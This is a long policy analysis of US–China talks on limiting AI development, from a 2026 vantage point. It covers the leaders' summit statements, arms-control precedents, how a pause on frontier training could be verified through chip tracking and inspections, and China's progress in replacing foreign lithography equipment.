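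Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a statement from China's state news agency quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In a speech at the regional economic summit both men attended, Trump called AI almost completely good but said it needed watching. He also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not permit rules that stifled AI.

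The most specific result concerned military use. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that he thought competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or who would monitor compliance.

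Even a well-defined version of this rule would limit how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command less than two months earlier. Nothing in the understanding would stop the command from buying better systems. The understanding does at least suggest that the two leaders can agree on a rule about AI while competing over it.

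Some reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), also claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". The phrase goes back to an interview Trump gave to NBC on 19 November. In the Reuters-based account in HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, Trump said he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what that meant, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions. The source is therefore one leader's spoken summary of a conversation, and the remark from Xi that Chinese state media published doesn't mention guardrails.

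The next day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, treats this as a significant change for a president who had long argued that regulation would help China. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

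Domestic politics may explain part of the shift. Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director because of technology outages, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unchecked data-centre construction. Shortly after the summit, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, published a post calling for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who warned that humans might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. A pause now has at least some open support in Congress, though one representative's post is far from a law.

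| Announcement | Who confirmed it | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Both governments, in writing | Nothing |
| Incident channel (September) | Both governments, in writing | Nothing |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent, in an interview | Military use of AI |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump, in remarks to reporters | Not specified |

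It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place or produced anything. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, dates the session to 27 November. Three days before that, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described it as planned for November.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. Reuters reports that the business left for that meeting is tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The article mentions no plan for an agreement on AI.

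### What China has proposed

Xi has consistently called for human control of AI, but his calls commit China to little. They are compatible with either halting frontier AI or building it quickly with good safeguards. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, he said countries should take AI's risks seriously and ensure that it is secure and controllable. Some experts took this as a hint that if China's open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) caused security problems, China might restrict them, which would again be a limit on release.

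China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated this on 28 September while praising the dialogue with the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 16 November, a reporter asked another spokesperson, Mao Ning, about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that governments shouldn't draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive groups, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" makes a UN treaty an unlikely first step, so any early limit would probably have to be bilateral.

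The most concrete Chinese terms come from a post by the state broadcaster CCTV around the start of September, which many observers read as a signal of China's conditions for the talks. CCTV asked the two sides to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. It also said that before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should prove, including through outside audits, that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already met much of this second condition, since the US government restricts American models more than Chinese ones and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

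The think tank also refers to a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Of the Chinese ideas, this comes closest to a limit on development. But a broadcaster's post isn't a negotiating offer, and this one doesn't specify a capability at which companies would have to stop.

Chinese officials have neither endorsed nor explicitly rejected a pause in any of these statements. Guo responded to Amodei's essay by saying that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global governance of AI, which some news reports presented as a rejection of a pause. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) shows that he was answering a question about an essay that also urged the United States to curb China's AI capabilities. The state-run *Global Times* more harshly called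 the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Both responses reject being held back by the United States, which isn't the same as rejecting a mutual pause. Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause may well be true, but it goes beyond anything they have said publicly.

If China took the same view of AI as it does of nuclear weapons, it would probably hold out for a common ceiling instead of a freeze at current levels. The Chinese government refuses to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal until the United States and Russia make large cuts to theirs. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. The comparison is imperfect because a government that feared losing control of AI would gain from a freeze even if it were behind.

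The Chinese Communist Party might have such a fear, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress suspects that the party worries more about a reckless American company than about Chinese companies, which the party thinks it can manage. A September essay by Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, fits that view. He warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. A government with that fear would want American companies to slow down, but might see less reason to restrain its own.

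### Russia's position

The Russian government isn't part of the AI dialogue or the incident channel. President Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the first summit of all three leaders. They signed a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable. The summary of the declaration in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) doesn't mention AI. Putin acknowledged that the declaration's goals weren't ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply.

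Xi also suggested regular high-level exchanges and a crisis channel among the three powers, and his foreign minister said officials would stay in contact. These contacts could eventually give Russia a way into talks about AI. For now, Trump describes the United States and China as the only serious competitors and seems to see no need to include anyone else. It is unclear from this whether Putin would support a pause, oppose one or ask for something in return.

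### From an incident channel to a limit on development

Governments would use an incident channel after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent from one country shut down a hospital in the other, officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. A limit on development would forbid some kinds of training before they could cause an incident, and each government would need a way to check that the other was obeying it. An incident channel doesn't provide that check, because a government secretly training a forbidden system would have no reason to report it.

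Even the channel needs more work than the September announcements suggest. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would treat accidents during AI research separately from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons.

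The channel could still help indirectly, because exchanging evidence about real incidents might show each government that the other also fears losing control. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks the American side could influence China a great deal just by showing honestly what it is observing and how it is responding. The think tank wanted American officials to begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

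Analysts mostly expect small steps. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. The results in Shenzhen did little to contradict him, since neither the military understanding nor the guardrails came with a written text. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University considered a conversation about risks the most realistic short-term goal. The Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). If he is right, the American government has a reason to accept safety measures only if they don't reduce that advantage.

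The Center for American Progress had more ambitious aims for the September talks. It wanted the two governments to define a security threat serious enough to make them slow development, and to set up a regular working group on how to slow it, though it didn't expect a treaty. It also wanted both governments to publish their research on controlling AI and the presidents to issue a joint statement about the danger. Of these ideas, the summit clearly delivered only the incident channel and a date for further talks. The Caixin article, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

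Testing seems the most likely route from the current talks to a limit, because Bessent wants to share testing methods and the Chinese side has reportedly suggested joint testing. If both governments used the same tests, they could later agree not to allow the release of models with a particular result, which would resemble what the United States already does at home. They could also agree that the developer of such a model must stop training more capable ones. That would be a pause, and Trump's statements so far suggest that he would refuse it unless an incident much worse than those of July changed his view of the danger.

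## Whether each side could check that the other had stopped

Great powers have often signed arms-control agreements with rivals they distrusted. How well these agreements worked depended partly on how easily each side could see what the other was doing.

### Earlier agreements between rivals

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It capped the total weight of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries agreed to build almost none for ten years. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch. The weight of a finished ship was harder to check, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than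 the 10,000 tons allowed. Japan, which wanted equality with the two largest navies, gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had only a vague idea of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,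 defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted the violation in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, but it did not stop one of its main sponsors from developing biological weapons. The crude historical count that puts the odds of a pause at about 5 percent includes biological weapons as its only success, so that estimate is probably too high.

The United States and the Soviet Union began nuclear arms control by limiting missile launchers, which satellites could see. The SALT I interim agreement of May 1972 froze the number on each side for five years. Each country checked the other with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers. But SALT I didn't limit warheads, which satellites can't count inside a missile, so both sides put several warheads on each missile. SALT II, signed in 1979, set further limits, but the United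 States never ratified it and stopped observing it in 1986.

Limits on warheads required inspections. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. It expired in 2009. New START, in force from 2011, allowed 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Russia suspended it in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in February 2026. The two treaties held for decades and then broke down over an unrelated dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) treats them as the clearest precedent for how an AI deal might end.

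Detecting a violation doesn't settle the dispute either. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a 1972 treaty on missile defences, but the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. If a country had to wait six years for its rival to admit to secretly training a forbidden AI system, it would probably have lost the AI race by then.

Large AI data centres, like missile launchers, are expensive and hard to hide. The calculations running on their chips are hard to observe from outside, as is a warhead inside a missile. Research into better training methods is hard to detect for the same reason as research in biology, which is that a small team can do much of it in an ordinary building.

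### What inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman try to explain why few rivals cut their forces equally, even though doing so could keep the same balance of power and save money. They propose that inspection assures a country that its rival is complying, but can also show it where the rival is weak and how to attack.

An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it makes the inspected side unsafe. If one side needs more proof than the other can safely allow, they can't agree, even if both want an agreement and intend to keep it. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three cases: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War superpowers, and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They calculate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries.

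Iraq illustrates this trade-off. UN inspectors had to visit sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. American intelligence also used the inspections to learn about the forces that protected him, and the United States and Britain bombed some of those forces in December 1998. Iraq had by then destroyed nearly all its banned weapons, but letting inspectors go everywhere would have put the regime at risk.

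The theory fits the other treaties fairly well. Counting battleships or missile silos revealed little that a rival didn't already know. Inspecting biological facilities would have revealed more, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan for such inspections, partly because it thought they would expose biodefence work and company secrets without reliably catching cheats.

With AI, the trade-off depends on what inspectors look at. Counting chips reveals little about how a country uses them, though a list of its data centres would also show an enemy what to attack. Monitoring what the chips do could reveal model designs and military work, so a government that feared for its secrets would accept less monitoring than Gan's upper limit allows.

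The problem applies to both superpowers. Monroe's claim that the United States would never audit its secret national laboratories concerns this trade-off. China would need some assurance about those laboratories, because the American government could run a forbidden project in one of them.

### The 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants superintelligence research halted. Under its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition through an executive council that could later admit other members.

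The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover any new model on that scale. People could keep using the existing one. The paper proposes a low limit because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous system.

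Governments would then have to find the chips. Owners would report theirs, and intelligence and police agencies would look for the rest through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory so that nobody could divert them.

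At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips in the monitored facilities. They would mainly check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would later add tamper-resistant devices to the chips, which would allow a wider range of work with fewer inspections.

The limit of 16 H100s works better for the banned runs than for the monitored ones. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only about 18 days to perform 10^22. A small laboratory could therefore carry out an unapproved run in the monitored range without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection. This matters little at first, because such a run is far too small to produce a frontier model.

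It would matter more as training methods improved. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, below the level that requires approval.

For this reason the draft also restricts research. Members would outlaw work that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, but would still allow narrow systems such as self-driving cars. To check compliance, they would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

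Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the offender's project. That could work against a small state, but it is much harder to imagine against the United States or China, since each would be both an enforcer and the other's main suspect. The draft partly allows for this by supporting each country's own efforts to verify compliance, so neither would have to rely entirely on shared inspectors.

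### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. *Plan A* covers most of the same topics as the draft agreement but has different priorities.

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the writing, the two countries would first jointly control the supply of new chips. Chip designers and factories, including Huawei and SMIC in China, could supply only licensed customers, and both governments would send auditors to check. The two countries would then find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC should lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 percent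 of them.

The chips would move to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could visit. Equipment there would show each side what the other was doing. This equipment doesn't exist yet but could be ready in one to two years, according to the project. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Cost is therefore unlikely to prevent a deal.

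In Plan A's scenario, the deal begins in 2029. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement describes the first step as a temporary full shutdown. During the early 2030s, both countries then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, until the five-year pause that precedes superintelligence in 2040. Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like this will happen.

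Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under audit, but this may give less assurance than it seems to. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project, a reader quotes an estimate that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the *world's* AI compute (with 80 percent confidence) without the United States getting clear evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal.

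The difference is large because China owns a small part of the world total. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, in which China owns 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 5.5 percent. On that basis, 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be about a quarter of China's. This estimate is very rough because the count leaves out chips whose owners nobody has identified, and China's share could change a lot by 2029.

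The two proposals also differ on how much hidden compute is too much. In the same discussion, the median estimate for a secret Chinese project is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. At 40 percent of top speed, that project could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's limit, in about half an hour.

Plan A can accept this because it compares a secret project with the open ones, which would have far more chips and would keep improving. It estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. The draft agreement argues instead that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Under that agreement the open projects would stop advancing, so even a slow secret project would eventually pass them.

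Finding most of the chips might be enough for a slowdown, but a long halt needs a much more complete count. Plan A also needs that fuller count once its long pause starts in 2035, though by then inspectors would have had several years to look for hidden sites.

### What inspectors could check now

A complete shutdown is the easiest thing to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* treats it as the last resort: if inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, the operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point, and inspectors can confirm that the chips stay off. But most pause proposals would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would usually have to tell permitted from forbidden work on the same chips.

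*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that physical inspection could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Most of the more technical methods need years of development, but a few look closer than the rest:

- **Slow links between groups of chips.** Engineers could connect 128 chips closely to each other but allow little data in or out of the group. That is enough to answer users' questions, but too little for many groups to train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the machines but not to any code.
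- **Repeating declared work.** A data centre would keep a record of what its chips had done, and the other side would repeat samples of it to see whether the results matched. If the verified jobs accounted for nearly all the chips' time, too little would be left for a forbidden run. Both countries would need to trust the place where this happened.
- **Secure devices beside each chip.** A tamper-resistant processor would check whether the contents of the chip's memory matched the declared job, without revealing them. One version could probably go through design and testing in under two years, and engineers could then add it to existing chips.

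All three are meant to answer the inspectors' question without showing them everything else, as Coe and Vaynman's trade-off requires. The slow links seem the most promising in the short run, because a government can accept them without letting anyone read its code.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions and concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one of its schemes, they would build special-purpose verification hardware and install it in data centres.

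These estimates come mostly from people who would like verification to work, and a hostile intelligence service would have years to look for flaws. I therefore expect the early part of any pause to depend on inspectors, cameras and spies. A two-year wait for the better equipment would be serious, because in Gan's baseline the response window becomes too short after about 19 months.

Governments could reduce the delay by preparing verification measures before they agree to anything. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to do this. That would modestly extend Bessent's plan to share testing methods, and it wouldn't require Trump to accept a limit first.

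| What inspectors want to know | Usable now | Needs development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Records, site visits, cameras | Chips that report their own location | Small or undeclared sites |
| Whether a data centre is off | Cutting the power and watching | Nothing major | Stops permitted services too |
| Whether chips are training a new model | Inspectors on site | Slow links, repeated work, secure devices | Training spread across sites |
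| Whether people are doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | Automated review of code | Experiments that need few chips |

Inspection also creates privacy risks for the public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that equipment for monitoring data centres could let a government read nearly everything people ask an AI. Plan A would protect some private use, but according to the critique, probably nothing would force governments to honour this. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work if it allowed much more private use, and that most alternatives would be worse for privacy. Even so, a check that reveals only whether a data centre is training an AI would be better than one that reads everything.

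### Why research is harder to monitor than chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that proposals concentrate on compute because machines in big buildings are easier for outsiders to find and count than data or algorithms. A researcher can memorize a new training method and take it elsewhere.

Researchers still need chips to test ideas, but often very few. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Eight H100s is half of what the draft agreement would let anybody own without monitoring. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

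Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full benefit only at large scale. A secret team with a few chips could come up with promising methods but would struggle to tell which of them would improve a frontier model. Strict control of large clusters therefore slows research as well as training.

The small number of experts also makes it easier to check that the other side has stopped. The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. It also estimates, speculatively, that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. A government running a secret project would protect its researchers from prosecution, so the law would do more to stop companies and academics than states.

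The paper lists 28 ways to check on research or discourage it, and several have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978, and AI companies could have similar resident auditors. An AI system could also review a company's code and report only possible violations. This would protect the company's other secrets, but both countries would have to trust the system. The list also includes lie detectors, although the evidence that they work is weak.

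A right to inspect also does little if governments won't use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

If AI systems came to do most AI research, interviews and whistleblowers would reveal less, because a secret project might need only a handful of people. A government can copy such a system in seconds, and some could run on ordinary computers. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more intensively than they could ethically monitor people, but an agreement would still be much easier to verify if it were reached before this change than after it.

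Plan A would make nearly all research public. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. This openness partly avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem, because inspectors can't expose methods that are already public. The plan also relies on regulators to ban dangerous methods.

Publication would also help secret projects. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, readers worried that somebody would publish a method so efficient that it needed few chips. One argued for restricting publication and having China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it without the other knowing. Restricting publication would keep the method from everybody else, but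 it wouldn't stop the two countries that matter most from using it.

Under one proposal, open projects would grow mainly by adding chips while regulators slowed the development of better methods, because methods spread to secret projects and chips don't. A sceptical reader thought regulators would be bad at slowing methods. He imagined a company publishing a vague account of a small improvement, and rivals copying it while officials in several countries were still discussing whether it mattered. He doubted that such regulation could slow progress by more than half, and trusted governments far more to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

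*Additional research for Plan A* says that an agreement to limit compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. But a limit on compute alone weakens each year as methods improve, so a long pause would need some control of research, even if inspectors could only partly check compliance.

Openness also affects who would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms would help attract China, but that Washington would be very unlikely to grant it. The two countries can't resolve that disagreement with better verification equipment.

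### Hidden clusters

A government could cheat by leaving existing chips out of the count, diverting new ones, misreporting what its declared data centres were doing, or spreading a forbidden project over many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden sites would be the first part of verification to fail as training came to require fewer chips.

Using public information, Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Intelligence agencies with access to sales records and informants should do better, but they would have a large gap to close.

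Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days, or 10^26 in nine and a half months. So satellites alone wouldn't be enough to enforce the draft agreement, and they might miss a training run as large as those that produced frontier models a few years ago.

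This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching mainly for buildings. Inspectors who know how many chips a factory made, and where each one went, can notice that some are missing without knowing where they are. The hidden stock would also shrink if the cheater couldn't replace failed chips. One reader of Plan A thinks most of the chips would break after about five years of use, but that is a guess.

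The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10 percent chance of success, because it would have to stay undetected and progress quickly enough to matter. The group concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth trying. A reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down.

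But China would also slow the United States down by signing and complying, so the objection explains why China might sign but not why it would cheat. Cheating makes sense only if the extra chance of winning is worth more than the risk of ending the deal, and even a chance below 10 percent may be too high if victory would be permanent. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain, so the 10 percent figure shouldn't carry much weight.

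Even good evidence of a violation might not lead to a response. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts might disagree about whether an AI agreement had been breached. In one episode of Plan A, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents argue until they reach a compromise. The critique objects that the plan has no better procedure for settling such disputes, even though each country could destroy much of the other's compute. One of the plan's authors replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that openness with hard bargaining would still be better than the present situation.

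A numerical limit makes disputes over violations less likely. If an agreement allows training runs of up to 10^24 FLOP and inspectors find one of 10^25, there is little to debate. Both proposals define their research bans less precisely, and a country that wanted to avoid a confrontation could always decide that the evidence was inconclusive.

### Chips made at home

Supply-chain records are most useful to the United States when American or allied companies hold them. If Nvidia designed a chip and TSMC made it, the US government can probably obtain both companies' records. If Huawei designed it and SMIC made it, the records are in China, where a government planning to cheat could alter them before inspectors arrived. China would have the same worry about chips that Intel made in the United States.

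Plan A deals with new production by putting auditors from both countries in the factories. Chips made before the agreement are harder to account for. The project's estimate of how much China could hide assumes China would start diverting chips one year in advance, and a government that started three years in advance might hide more. Inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with its machines, its electricity use and its purchases of wafers and memory. This should expose a large discrepancy, but it might miss one of a few percent.

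A secret chip factory is less of a concern for now. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that a factory making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today, and that this will probably remain true for several years. Even after that, a secret factory would be easier to find than the small clusters of chips that inspectors would have to look for anyway.

The more immediate problem is that a country may refuse to let inspectors into a factory others already know about. If China stayed out of an agreement, other countries would have to estimate its chip output from satellite images, imports and spies. Imports would become a less reliable guide as China replaced foreign machines and materials with its own. An agreement would therefore be easier to verify if China joined it while its chipmakers still depended on foreign suppliers.

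## How China is replacing foreign chipmaking machines

Chinese fabs depend less on foreign machines each year, and they can now buy Chinese equipment for many chipmaking steps. The main exception is lithography, so it largely determines how long restrictions could hold China back.

### Why lithography is the hardest step to replace

A lithography machine projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, add new material and inspect the result. A fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, because a chip has many layers.

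The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the machine focuses on the wafer. The factor k1 depends on the mask, the photoresist and the fab's skill. In a single exposure, k1 can't go below 0.25, and 0.28 is about as low as fabs get in practice.

An immersion DUV machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nm and holds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The smallest feature it can print is therefore 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm. Without the water, the numerical aperture would be about 0.93 and the smallest feature about 58 nm. An EUV machine has a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nm, so it can print features of about 11 nm.

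These sizes don't match the names of process nodes, which stopped describing real measurements long ago. The finest repeated lines on a 7 nm chip are roughly 15 to 20 nm wide. An immersion machine can't print them in one exposure, but a fab can use multiple patterning, which means printing some of the lines, then shifting the pattern and printing more in the gaps. In principle, two exposures can produce lines about 20 nm wide, and four can produce lines about 10 nm wide. Some versions replace some of the exposures with extra rounds of deposition and etching.

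Multiple patterning is slow. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, but they finish only about 80 an hour if a layer needs four exposures. Each exposure must also line up with the earlier ones. The ASML machines align patterns to within 2.5 nm, which is about 6 percent of the width of a 40 nm line but a quarter of the width of a 10 nm line.

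Each extra exposure also adds a chance of defects. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers, and each exposure, with the steps that go with it, has a 1 percent chance of ruining the chip. About 90 percent of chips survive with one exposure per layer, and about 67 percent survive with four.

EUV avoids most of these costs, but EUV machines are much harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. A rival can't hire all of the same suppliers. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes the optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML.

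### What the restrictions have cut off since 2019

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of EUV machines to China, according to Potkin's December 2025 Reuters investigation, *How China built its ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival the West*. The Dutch government has barred these sales since 2019, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

The US government also targeted individual companies. In 2019 it put the technology company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to a company without a licence. It added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in 2020 and YMTC, which makes flash memory, in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020 and then began supporting Chinese toolmakers.

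In October 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) describes how YMTC has worked since that year without new American machines or American servicing for the ones it already owned. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, lost access to American equipment in January 2025.

The Netherlands extended its own controls to the best DUV machines in 2023. Since 7 September 2024 it has also required licences for two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Exports remain possible with a licence, and the AI Futures Project reports that China can still import a version of the 1980i, which can make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning.

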